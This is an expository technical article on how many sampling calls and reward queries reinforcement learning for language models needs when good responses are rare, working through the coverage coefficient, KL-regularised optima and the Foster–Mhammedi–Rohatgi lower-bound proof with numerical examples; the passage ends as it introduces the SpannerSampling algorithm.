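# How many samples exploration needs when a language model is the only source of candidate responses

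## The two costs of searching for rare good responses

A language model responds to a prompt, such as a mathematical statement to prove, by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a judge scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Exploration is the choice of which responses to try. It becomes hard when the starting model almost never writes a good response, because training cannot reinforce a response that the model never produced.

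The number of responses a learner must generate to find the ones worth scoring can differ enormously from the number it needs scored. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) presents a mathematical framework for counting the two separately.

### Policies, rewards and the penalty for departing from the base model

In this section, x is a prompt and y is a complete response. A policy π assigns each response a probability π(y|x). Exploration starts from a policy called the base model, π_ref, which developers usually train on large amounts of text and sometimes also fine-tune on examples. The reward r(x,y) is the average score that the judge gives to response y, which ranges from 0 to a maximum R_max. The judge may be a person, a test suite or a proof checker.

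A learner could simply aim for the highest average reward, but developers usually want to keep much of what the base model already does well. Theory and practice therefore share a modified goal, the KL-regularised reward:

J_β(π) = average reward of π − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the base model. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets π move further from π_ref.

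The best policy for this goal has a simple formula. Fix one prompt and let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the base model. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, π* takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescales so that they sum to one. To see that nothing beats it, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into J_β makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

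J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the same optimum for a finite set of actions, with η in place of 1/β. The calculation also shows that π falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*, averaged over prompts, an identity that *PoEM* (2026) uses to predict the results of reinforcement learning. To come within ε of the optimum, a learner must therefore produce a policy whose average divergence from π* is at most ε/β. Adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy or any policy's shortfall, since every response to that prompt gains equally.

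π* may be very hard to reach, even though it is easy to write down. The formula contains the reward of every possible response, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

### Reward queries and sampling calls

Foster and colleagues count reward queries and sampling calls separately. T_data is the number of reward queries, the responses that the learner submits for a score. T_comp is the number of sampling calls, the requests for a fresh response, and is a proxy for computation. T_data can be far smaller than T_comp, since a learner may generate a thousand responses and submit two of them.

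In proof search, for example, a language model can write candidate proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. The checker's verdict then acts as the reward. Checking time varies greatly between tools. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on cloud services for Lean, measured a median of 0.75 seconds per proof for a server built for fast checking and 5.14 seconds for running Lean directly, on a workload of 5,000 proofs. On a different workload, a stricter checker called Comparator took a median of 95.7 seconds and processed 0.026 requests a second. At that rate, a million checks would take about 445 days, compared with five and a half days for the fast server at its measured rate of 2.13 a second.

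Developers can buy more machines to check proofs. According to *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), the developers of Kimina-Prover Preview reported using 640 processor cores for verification during reinforcement learning, and those of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reported using thousands to run Lean during its search. The paper proposes a learned evaluator for laboratories that can't afford that much computing power. Its own setup allows each proof 60 seconds, with a second attempt after a timeout. Human judges are slower still, and developers can't recruit thousands of expert mathematicians for a training run.

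Foster and colleagues cite these cases as their reason for treating reward data as often the scarcer resource. That is fair for strict checkers and human experts. It fits less well when a check takes under a second and a large model needs minutes to write a long proof, because sampling may then use most of the budget. Counting samples and scores separately is useful in either case, because a method that needs fewer scores may do nothing to reduce the number of samples.

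### How long a rare response takes to appear

Suppose each response from the base model is good with probability p, independently of the others. The number of draws until the first good one follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. If p = 10⁻⁶, finding a good response takes a million draws on average.

The number of draws needed for a first success can differ greatly from the average. The chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses for independent random sampling. When p is one in a million, a million draws give only about a 63% chance of success. A learner who wants 95% confidence needs N = log(0.05)/log(1 − p) draws, which is about 3/p, or three million. The chance of success is also never more than N·p, so ten thousand draws succeed at most 1% of the time. Most impossibility proofs in the area start from this crude bound,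 which adds up the chances of the separate draws.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures the same quantity as "samples-to-correct", the average number of samples until a method selects a correct response. It reports this figure for random sampling from the base model and for a method that picks out diverse responses. Breaking the figure down by question matters because p varies between prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 10⁻⁶, the average success rate is about 5%, but each prompt in the harder half still needs a million draws on average.

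### The coverage coefficient

The waiting-time calculation assumes a sharp line between good and bad responses. The theory replaces that line with a comparison between the base model and the policy that the learner is after. The coverage coefficient C_cov is the largest value of

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts and all complete responses. (A token-level version compares one step at a time and can be far smaller.) If C_cov is 1,000, the best policy makes no response more than a thousand times as likely as the base model does.

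A model with only two possible responses shows how the coefficient behaves. Let the good response have reward 1 and base probability p, and let the bad one have reward 0. The formula for π* gives

C_cov = exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

With p = 10⁻⁶, different choices of β lead to very different problems:

| β | exp(1/β) | C_cov | Chance of the good response under π* | Highest KL-regularised reward |
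|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 21,600 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 0.072 | 1.08 million | about 518,000 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | about 998,000 | 0.998 | 0.31 |

The switch happens near β = 0.072 because a policy that always gives the good response has a divergence of log(10⁶), about 13.8, from the base model. That policy gains one unit of reward and incurs a penalty of 13.8β, and the two are equal at β = 1/13.8. For larger β, the regularised optimum stays mostly the same as the base model. At β = 0.1 the best possible policy still answers badly about 98% of the time, and a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 can return the base model unchanged without any search. At β = 0.05 the reward from the good response exceeds the penalty, and C_cov has risen almost to 1/p, the expected number of samples needed to find that response.

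The second column of the table is an upper bound on the third, and this holds for any number of responses. The ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) equals exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). The numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). Because rewards are never negative, the denominator is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is also at least 1. Therefore C_cov ≤ exp(R_max/β), however rare the good responses are. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so only the range of the reward matters.

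R_max in this bound is the range of the total reward for a complete response. If rewards accumulate over a path with no limit on its length, the likelihood ratio can grow without limit too. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The base policy chooses between them uniformly, and the best policy takes the rewarded action with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). A path that takes the rewarded action N times has likelihood ratio (2q)^N. At β = 1, each step multiplies the ratio by about 1.46, so twenty steps multiply it by about 2,000.

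C_cov gives an upper bound on the expected waiting time. For any set of responses, the probability that the best policy π* produces a response in the set is at most C_cov times the base model's probability. So if π* gives a good response at least half the time, the base model gives one with probability at least 1/(2·C_cov), and the expected wait is at most 2·C_cov draws.

The converse can fail badly, because the coefficient can be large even when good responses are common. Suppose one response has reward 1 and base probability 10⁻⁶, another has reward 0.99 and base probability one half, and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.001 the coefficient is about 42,000, because the optimum gives the rare response far more probability than the base model does, for an extra hundredth of a point of reward. Yet half of all draws, on average, yield a response that is nearly as good. Foster and colleagues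 informally describe C_cov as the number of base-model draws before high reward appears by chance. That description is accurate for problems like the one in the table's last row, but in this example it overstates the number of draws needed.

### Linear softmax policies

A learner can need many samples but few scores only if responses have something in common, so that the score of one gives information about others. If there are a million unrelated responses and only one is good, the learner can recognise the good one only by submitting candidates to the judge, so the number of scores grows with the number of samples.

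The theory supplies this through features. Each prompt and response together have a feature vector φ(x,y), a list of d numbers that describe the response. A linear softmax policy reweights the base model by a linear score of those features:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where θ is a list of d adjustable weights and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Setting θ to zero gives back the base model. If the true reward is itself linear, r(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩, comparison with the formula for π* shows that the best policy is exactly π_θ*.

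Realizability is the assumption that the best policy lies somewhere in the learner's class, so that some allowed θ* produces it. It has a strong consequence. Two expressions for the same policy must agree, and so for any two responses to one prompt

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩.

Reward differences are linear in feature differences, even without the assumption that rewards are linear in features. With noiseless scores, d pairs of responses whose feature differences are linearly independent would determine every other reward difference. For d = 1,000, that takes at most 2,000 scores, whether the responses of interest have base probability 10⁻² or 10⁻⁹. Noise raises the number, but Foster and colleagues point to an existing method, XPO, that needs on the order of d²/ε² reward queries regardless of coverage.

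This arithmetic leaves out how the learner finds those informative responses. In the framework, the learner does not know φ in advance and sees a response's features only after sampling it. The direction that matters may belong to a response that the base model almost never generates.

The linear form has a loose counterpart in real networks. A transformer language model turns the text so far into a long vector, and its last layer takes linear combinations of that vector's entries to score each possible next token. If every layer except the last is frozen, training can only change those linear combinations, and the frozen layers supply the features. Foster and colleagues also cite some evidence that fine-tuning a full model works in a roughly similar way, because the weights move so little that the network's output changes almost linearly. The match is imperfect because a real network normalises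 its probabilities at every token, while the formula above normalises once for the whole response.

This idealisation limits the algorithms more than the impossibility proofs. An impossibility proof for these simple problems also applies to any learner meant to handle a richer family that includes them, but an algorithm that relies on linear features has no guarantee without them. Foster and colleagues describe the extension to general nonlinear models as perhaps the most important question they leave open.

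### What an oracle lower bound establishes

A proof that every learner needs many samples must first specify what a learner can do. Complexity theorists do this with an oracle, an idealised interface that answers one kind of request, and they count requests instead of measuring running time. Foster and colleagues define two sampling oracles. With the weak oracle, the learner chooses a prompt and receives one response from the base model, together with its features. With the strong oracle, the learner also chooses a setting of θ and receives a response from π_θ. Each request counts as one sampling call.

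The strong oracle favors the learner. For long responses, drawing exactly from π_θ may take a lot of computation in practice, yet it counts as a single call. This makes lower bounds more convincing, since a learner who fails with the strong oracle also fails with the weak one. For algorithms, a weaker oracle is preferable, and the paper's algorithms use only the weak one, which any ordinary language model can provide.

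An oracle lower bound is a minimum number of requests that every algorithm using the interface needs, however much it computes between requests. The usual proof hides a randomly chosen answer and shows that each request is unlikely to reveal anything about it. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives an example in which a sampler may draw next tokens from the base model after any partial response, and may also use a reward model to assess unfinished responses. For responses of length T, the hard case hides a random sequence of 2T/3 choices with B options each. A sampler limited to Q requests can try at most Q candidates, so it finds the hidden sequence with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). With ten options per step and T = 30, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a sampler making a trillion requests has at most a one in a hundred million chance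 of success.

The guarantee applies only to the kind of model access it assumes. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) compares sampling a next token with reading logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Sampling is the weaker kind of access. If no token's probability is too small, repeated sampling can estimate the logits to accuracy ε, but the number of draws grows in proportion to the vocabulary size and to 1/ε². One logit request may therefore replace many sampling calls, so a lower bound on one kind of request implies little by itself about the other.

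Foster and colleagues designed their oracles not to reveal log-probabilities, partly to simplify the proof, and they acknowledge that this information might help a learner. An earlier framework, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), returns the log-probability of each sampled response and still yields a lower bound, though for the related problem of a model improving itself. None of these counts apply to a learner that reads the network's weights directly or starts from solutions written by people.

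Other hardness results limit how fast an algorithm can run, and they rest on a conjecture. They show that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another that researchers believe is hard. Foster and colleagues prove such a result for methods that build exploration into the training objective, assuming a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In its standard form, the hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses.

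The hypothesis is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that solve 3SAT in time 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. A theorem that assumes the hypothesis is now unsupported until someone derives it, or a weaker version, from another assumption. Brunner and colleagues show that many such results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't refute but which is unproved. The counts of sampling calls are unaffected because their proofs don't assume that any computation is slow.

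## Proof that rare responses force many sampling calls

The main lower bound on sampling calls is Theorem 2.1 of Foster and colleagues. Roughly, a learner that can't get a large share of all possible responses scored must make a number of sampling calls proportional to the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by β. They prove this by hiding one good response among many and showing that almost every request returns an answer the learner could have predicted.

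### Statement of the theorem

Fix two numbers, C* and Y, both at least 2, and consider every problem that meets these conditions:

- There are at most Y possible responses.
- The coverage coefficient C_cov is at most C*.
- The learner's class consists of the linear softmax policies whose weight vector θ has length at most 1, and the best policy belongs to it.
- Feature vectors have d entries and length at most 1, and the rewards of two responses differ by at most 1.

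Suppose a learner succeeds on all of these problems. Success means that, with probability at least 3/4, it returns a policy whose KL-regularised reward is within 1/4 of the best possible. Then

either T_data ≥ Y/8, or T_comp ≥ Ω(min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*}).

Ω means "at least some fixed positive constant times", where the constant doesn't depend on β, d, C* or Y. The tolerances of 1/4 come from the proof. They are loose, so the result also covers any learner with a stricter guarantee.

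In the first alternative, the learner gets an eighth of all responses scored. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, Y is about 10⁴⁷⁰, so no real learner can do this. That leaves the other alternative, the minimum of three terms.

C* is the waiting time for a rare response. The term e^(1/(2β)) limits the bound, because very rare responses are not worth pursuing when the penalty for leaving the base model is heavy. At β = 0.2 this limit is about 12 calls, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing however poor the coverage is. At β = 0.1 the limit is 148, and at β = 0.05 it is 22,026. When rewards range over one unit, C_cov can be as large as e^(1/β), so the limit is the square root of the largest possible coverage. Foster and colleagues state the bound more loosely in their introduction, using e^(1/β) instead of its square root.

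The remaining term, e^(β²d/2), matters only for the strong oracle. It accounts for learners that guess a good θ and sample from the corresponding policy. When d is at least 1/β³, this term is at least e^(1/(2β)) and no longer affects the bound.

### What the learner knows and may ask

At the start, the learner knows the sets of prompts, responses and allowed weights θ, but not the base model's probabilities or the feature map φ. It can call the strong oracle with any allowed θ, and the weak oracle is the special case θ = 0. It can also submit any response to the judge, even one it has never sampled, and can choose each request based on all earlier answers.

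OnlineDPO, a common training method, fits this interface because it never needs the features of a response it hasn't drawn. In each round, it chooses θ by least squares so that differences in the features of past responses match differences in their scores. It then draws two new responses from π_θ and has both scored.

### A hidden response and a hidden direction

The hard problems have a single prompt. The response set contains a null response, written 0, and Y − 1 others. Nature picks one of these others at random as the good response y*, and independently picks a direction θ* at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The rest follows from these two secrets:

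- The base model gives y* with probability ε_ref = max{1/C*, e^(−1/(2β))} and the null response otherwise.
- The features of y* are θ* itself, and every other response has features equal to zero.
- The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else.

The Y − 2 unused responses have probability zero under the base model, and therefore under every π_θ, because reweighting can't make a zero probability positive. They prevent a learner from working out by elimination which response to submit to the judge.

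This problem meets all the theorem's conditions. The reward equals ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩, so the best policy is π_θ*. No policy can make a response more than 1/ε_ref times as likely as the base model does, and 1/ε_ref is at most C*.

If the learner makes a strong call with weights θ, the chance of seeing the good response is

π_θ(y*) = ε_ref · w / (1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · w), where w = exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β).

When θ points close to θ*, w is huge and the call almost always returns y*. When θ is nearly perpendicular to θ*, w is about 1 and y* is as rare as under the base model. The learner can keep drawing until y* turns up, or it can try to guess θ*. The search ends once y* appears, because the features of y* are θ*. Scores hardly matter here, and nearly all the difficulty is in sampling.

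The second term in the formula for ε_ref keeps the good response worth finding. The best KL-regularised reward in this problem is

β log(1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · e^(1/β)) ≥ 1 − β log(1/ε_ref) ≥ 1/2,

where the last step uses ε_ref ≥ e^(−1/(2β)). If y* were much rarer than this, a learner could return the base model unchanged and still be within 1/4 of the optimum.

### Why no learner finds it much sooner

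The proof compares the real run of the learner with an imaginary run in which every sampling call returns the null response and every score is 0.

In the imaginary run, the answers are the same whatever y* and θ* are, so the learner's final policy can't depend on them. The good response y* is equally likely to be any of Y − 1 candidates, so the final policy gives it an average probability of at most 1/(Y − 1). To succeed, the policy must give y* a probability of at least 1/4, because the optimum is at least 1/2, the tolerance is 1/4, and no policy's KL-regularised reward exceeds the probability it gives to y*. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 4/(Y − 1), so the learner succeeds in the imaginary run at most half the time when Y is at least 9. (Smaller values of Y are trivial.)

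The real and imaginary runs are identical until a real answer is nonzero. To bound the probability of a nonzero answer, Foster and colleagues replace the imaginary answers with real ones, one request at a time. Consider a request made when all earlier answers were zero. The learner has learned nothing from those answers, so its request is independent of both secrets, however it adapts. If the request is a reward query, the probability that it is for y* is at most 1/(Y − 1).

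If it is a sampling call with weights θ, the chance of a non-null answer is the average of π_θ(y*) over the random direction θ*. This is where the geometry of high dimensions enters. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all points lie nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The points θ* with ⟨θ, θ*⟩ > β form a small region called a spherical cap, which covers at most a fraction e^(−β²d/2) of the sphere. Inside the cap, the proof allows for the worst and assumes that the call returns y* for certain. Outside it, w is at most e, about 2.72, so the chance is at most 2.72 · ε_ref. One call therefore succeeds with probability at most

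2.72 · ε_ref + e^(−β²d/2).

Adding up all the requests gives a bound on success in the real run:

1/2 + T_comp · (2.72 · ε_ref + e^(−β²d/2)) + T_data/(Y − 1).

If T_data is below Y/8, the last term is less than 0.15. By assumption, the learner succeeds with probability at least 3/4, so the middle term must be at least 0.1. Since 1/ε_ref is the smaller of C* and e^(1/(2β)), rearranging gives the theorem. The calculation averages over the secrets y* and θ*, so a learner with too few calls fails on at least one choice of them, even if it randomises its decisions.

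With the weak oracle, every call has θ = 0 and finds y* with probability exactly ε_ref, so the bound doesn't depend on the cap and holds in any dimension. With the strong oracle, the dimension matters. For example, suppose d = 2, β = 0.05 and ε_ref = 10⁻⁴. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle always include one within 60 degrees of θ*, and sampling from the policy for that direction returns y* at least 69% of the time. A handful of strong calls is then enough to find y*, while the weak oracle needs about ten thousand.

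### The bound in numbers

When β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and C* = 10,000, both exponential terms equal e¹⁰, about 22,026, so C* is the smallest of the three terms. The base probability is ε_ref = 10⁻⁴, and the best KL-regularised reward is 0.05 · log(1 − 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ · e²⁰), or about 0.54. The best policy gives the good response 99.998% of the time. The theorem gives a lower bound of order 10⁴ sampling calls, up to its unspecified constant.

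The next table shows why choosing θ freely helps so little. It lists the chance that one strong call returns y* at different degrees of alignment between θ* and a θ of length 1, and the share of directions aligned with θ* at least that well.

| ⟨θ, θ*⟩ | Chance that the call returns y* | Share of directions this well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| 0.05 | 0.00027 | at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
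| 0.1 | 0.00074 | at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.2 | 0.0054 | at most 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.46 | 0.50 | at most 10⁻³⁶⁷ |

We can calculate the constant for this example. Suppose Y is extremely large and the learner asks for only a few thousand scores. The terms that involve Y are then negligible, and the probabilities contributed by the sampling calls must add up to 0.75. Each call contributes 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, the figure from the proof, so the learner needs about 2,400 calls.

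The step that uses the cap weakens the bound by a factor of three. The average of w over the sphere is at most exp(1/(2dβ²)), because one coordinate of a random point on the sphere has no heavier tails than a normal variable with variance 1/d. Here this average is at most 1.025, so a call succeeds with probability at most 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, and the floor rises to about 7,300 calls. Sampling directly from the base model takes about 13,900 draws to find y* with probability 3/4, so even the best possible use of the strong oracle saves less than half the calls. The same estimate shows that d ≥ 1/β², here 400, is enough to keep the floor within a constant factor of 1/ε_ref.

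### How hard are ordinary problems with the same coverage?

The theorem is about the worst-case problems for a given coverage. In these problems, a failed response has zero features, so the learner gets no information from it about where to look next. Real failures are usually more informative. For example, a flawed proof may contain the right lemma.

Suppose the example keeps its numbers but gains a third response with base probability 0.01, features θ*/2 and reward 1/2. The coverage coefficient barely changes, falling from just under 10,000 to about 9,950. But the learner now needs only 100 draws on average to find the third response, whose features reveal the direction θ*. It can then return π_θ* immediately, and a strong call with those weights gives y* with probability above 0.99. Two problems with almost the same coverage therefore differ a hundredfold in the number of draws they need.

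Foster and colleagues stress that their construction needs only one prompt, so the hardness doesn't come from having many. Using a single prompt also means that nothing learned on easy prompts can carry over to hard ones. If θ* also governed an easier prompt where a good response has probability 0.1, about ten draws on that prompt would reveal θ*.

A learner that must guarantee success on every problem with coverage C* can't rely on such help, and for that purpose the bound is close to the best possible. SpannerSampling, an algorithm in the same paper, needs a number of weak calls proportional to C_cov, times factors such as the dimension and the accuracy. For a particular model and task, though, a large C_cov doesn't prove that exploration needs many calls.

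### Features known in advance

If the learner knew the feature map φ from the start, it could search the response set for the one response with non-zero features and would need no sampling calls. But searching through 10⁴⁷⁰ responses is no easier than sampling. Foster and colleagues point out that, with φ known, they would need an extra rule to exclude such a search by allowing the learner to submit only responses it has already sampled.

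Much of the earlier theory of linear bandits (problems in which a learner picks among many actions with linear rewards) assumes a different oracle, which takes a θ and returns the response with the highest value of ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩. On the hard problems, a learner with this oracle would find y* in about two calls, because for a random θ the value for y* is positive half the time while all other values are zero.

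Language models provide no efficient version of this oracle. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proves that finding the single most likely response of a token-by-token model is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that have none so far. Using the oracle would reduce the number of calls but require far more computation in each one.

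### Log-probabilities and logits

The oracle also does not return the log-probability of the response it samples. Features determine how the difference between two responses' log-probabilities changes with θ, but not the value of either log-probability. Foster and colleagues describe a more general oracle that returns log π_θ(y|x) with each sample, and warn that lower bounds for it may be harder to prove.

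For the strong oracle the difficulty is real, because their own hard problems become easy. The log-probability of the null response under π_θ is

log(1 − ε_ref) − log(1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)).

One call at θ = 0 reveals ε_ref. After that, each null answer reveals ⟨θ, θ*⟩, so d calls in independent directions determine θ*, and the learner can return π_θ* without seeing y*. In the example with d = 8,000, this takes 8,001 calls, about as many as the search, so it saves nothing. With β = 0.02, d = 125,000 and coverage of 7 × 10¹⁰, about 125,000 calls would replace tens of billions. The learner would have to detect changes of about 10⁻¹² in a log-probability, which double precision can represent but single precision generally can't when a probability is this close to 1.

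This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for XPO, the exploration method that needs few scores whatever the coverage. XPO draws only two responses per round, but its training objective includes a bonus that contains log π_θ(y|x) itself, which the oracle doesn't supply. The theorem implies that, in the worst case, a learner limited to these oracles must make a great many sampling calls to choose each round's θ. Whether a learner can minimise the XPO objective efficiently by other means is a separate computational question.

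Log-probabilities don't help a learner using the weak oracle on these problems. Each null answer would come with log(1 − ε_ref), from which the learner could infer that a ten-thousandth of the probability lies elsewhere, but not where.

Reading next-token logits is more powerful than sampling. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) defines a logit query as one where the learner chooses any opening text and receives the scores of all possible next tokens. The base model in the hard problems has only two possible responses, so a learner could follow the less likely branch and read off y* with about one query per token. But a real model gives every token some probability, so the number of branches grows exponentially with length. The same paper notes that part of a model's structure may come from sequences so rare that no algorithm will find them, even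 with logit queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* addresses the related worry that a learner might query texts the model would almost never produce, and proves that its own algorithm doesn't depend on such queries.

### Coverage bounds when the learner sees likelihoods

*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, an earlier paper, shows that coverage remains necessary when the learner sees likelihoods but samples only from the base model. Responses are judged by the base model's own likelihoods, with no external scores. The goal, called sharpening, is a new model that usually gives the response most likely under the base model. The learner takes n random prompts, draws N responses to each, and sees the base model's probability for every response drawn. The total number of samples is m = n · N.

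Coverage has a slightly different meaning here. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the base probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half, the coverage is (10 + 10,000)/2 = 5,005. The theorem constructs a class Π of possible base models with coverage at most about C. To put more than half the probability on the right response for all but a fraction ε of prompts, any learner needs at least a constant times

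C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples. In the constructed class, log|Π| is proportional to d · (1 + log(C/ε)), where d is a parameter that sets the size of the class. The bound therefore simplifies to C · d/ε². With C = 1,000, d = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is five million samples, up to a constant.

Likelihoods don't help because they give the probability of the response the learner already has, say 0.001, but not a way to find a likelier one.

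Theorem 2.1 covers learners that have an outside judge and may sample from any policy in their class, but it fixes the error at 1/4, so it doesn't show how the number of sampling calls grows as the error shrinks. The sharpening bound does depend on accuracy and the size of the model class, but it applies only when the samples come from the base model.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* also describes two ways around its bound. A learner that decides how many responses to draw for each prompt can reduce the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε, a factor of ten at ε = 0.1, though the number of responses it needs still grows with coverage. A learner that explores by sampling from its own successive policies doesn't need coverage if the model class has enough structure, but the quantity that measures this structure can be as large as a coverage coefficient in the worst case. This second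 result also assumes that the learner can solve each training problem exactly, and it doesn't count the computation this takes.

Later work shows that poor coverage can also make scores unreliable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a learner that sees likelihoods and uses an imperfect reward model in place of the true judge. They measure coverage as an average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the target policy π*. For a coverage limit C, they show that some problem forces any method to fall short of the target by at least

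¼ · √(C · mean squared error of the reward model),

however many samples it draws. The error in this formula is an average over the base model's responses, which rare responses barely affect. A reward model that is wrong by a full point on a response of probability 10⁻⁴, and right everywhere else, has a mean squared error of only 10⁻⁴. With C = 10,000, the guaranteed loss is a quarter of a point. A learner with a checker that never errs avoids this second problem but still has to find the response.

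*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes similar access, on the grounds that current software can quickly draw and score many responses in parallel. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives lower bounds on training samples and reward queries, and the proof of its sample bound again adds up the small chances of success on separate draws.

### Demonstrations, hints and edited prompts

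The bound no longer applies if the learner receives a demonstration, which is a good response from outside the search, for instance from a person. In the hard problem with ε_ref = 10⁻⁴, a learner that receives y* can, without any sampling calls, return the policy that always answers y*. That policy's KL-regularised reward is 1 − 0.05 · log(10,000), or 0.54, which is practically the optimum. Whether the demonstration saves any work overall depends on where it came from.

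Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, study a method that gives the model the opening part of a correct solution and trains it to finish the rest, while also training it on the original problem. They prove that on some problems with responses of H tokens, after T rounds with N samples each, this method's success rate exceeds that of ordinary reinforcement learning by at least 1 − T · N · e^(−H). With H = 30 and a million samples in total, the difference is at least 0.9999999, so this method almost always succeeds and ordinary reinforcement learning almost never does.

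In their main experiments, however, Setlur and colleagues get the correct solutions from the base model itself. They draw responses to each problem until one is correct, so at a success probability of 10⁻⁴ they need the same ten thousand draws on average as before. If R attempts per problem are enough to find a solution, the bound on the later training depends on R only through its logarithm. They also use solutions from a different family of models, in which case the learner doesn't have to search because another system has already found the solutions.

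A hint reveals less than a full solution. In an example from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model must find the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Without help, it may misread the numerals in every attempt and score zero each time. A strong hint leads it to subtract 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7, which leaves −56. So b + 7 must divide 56, and only a few cases remain. The hints appear only during training, and the judge's standard doesn't change.

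Hints need a source of information. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) compares opening portions of a reference solution with five levels of hints written by a language model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses both opening portions and a method that adds a stronger teacher model's logits to the model's own. These methods suit problems that someone has already solved or that a better model can solve, but offer much less for a theorem that nobody has proved.

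A learner could also try different wordings of the prompt without any outside knowledge. The oracle allows this because it accepts any prompt in its set, but the hard problems contain only one prompt, so they don't show whether this helps. Rewording can reduce the number of draws, but the learner still has to search. Suppose a good response has probability 10⁻⁶ under the original prompt, and one of a thousand possible rewordings raises this to 10⁻². If the learner picks a rewording at random for each draw, its chance of success is at least 10⁻⁵ per draw. On average it then needs at most 100,000 draws, compared with a million using the original prompt and a hundred if it already knew the right wording.

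A model that scores unfinished responses can also guide sampling. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives a condition under which this guidance reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps T. The score of each partial response must match the average score of its continuations to within an error of order 1/T. This shifts work to training the scoring model, which can itself require examples of successful responses.

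### Reading the weights

In the hard problem, a learner that could read φ from the network's weights would also learn y* and θ*. It is an open question whether anyone can extract a rare good response from a real network with less work than it takes to sample one.

The most closely related research estimates the probability of rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no example of it. Sampling then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the network's internal activations to study events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where plain sampling is infeasible.

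These methods estimate how often a token that the researcher has named in advance is the model's top choice when the input varies at random. A learner searching for an unknown proof has a fixed prompt and no target to name. Access to activations can supply information that sampling practically never would, but estimating how rare a known output is doesn't produce the proof the learner is looking for.

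## An algorithm whose cost tracks coverage

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling in response to their own lower bound. The algorithm draws every response it uses from the base model. Its number of sampling calls is proportional to the coverage coefficient, but its number of reward queries doesn't grow with coverage.

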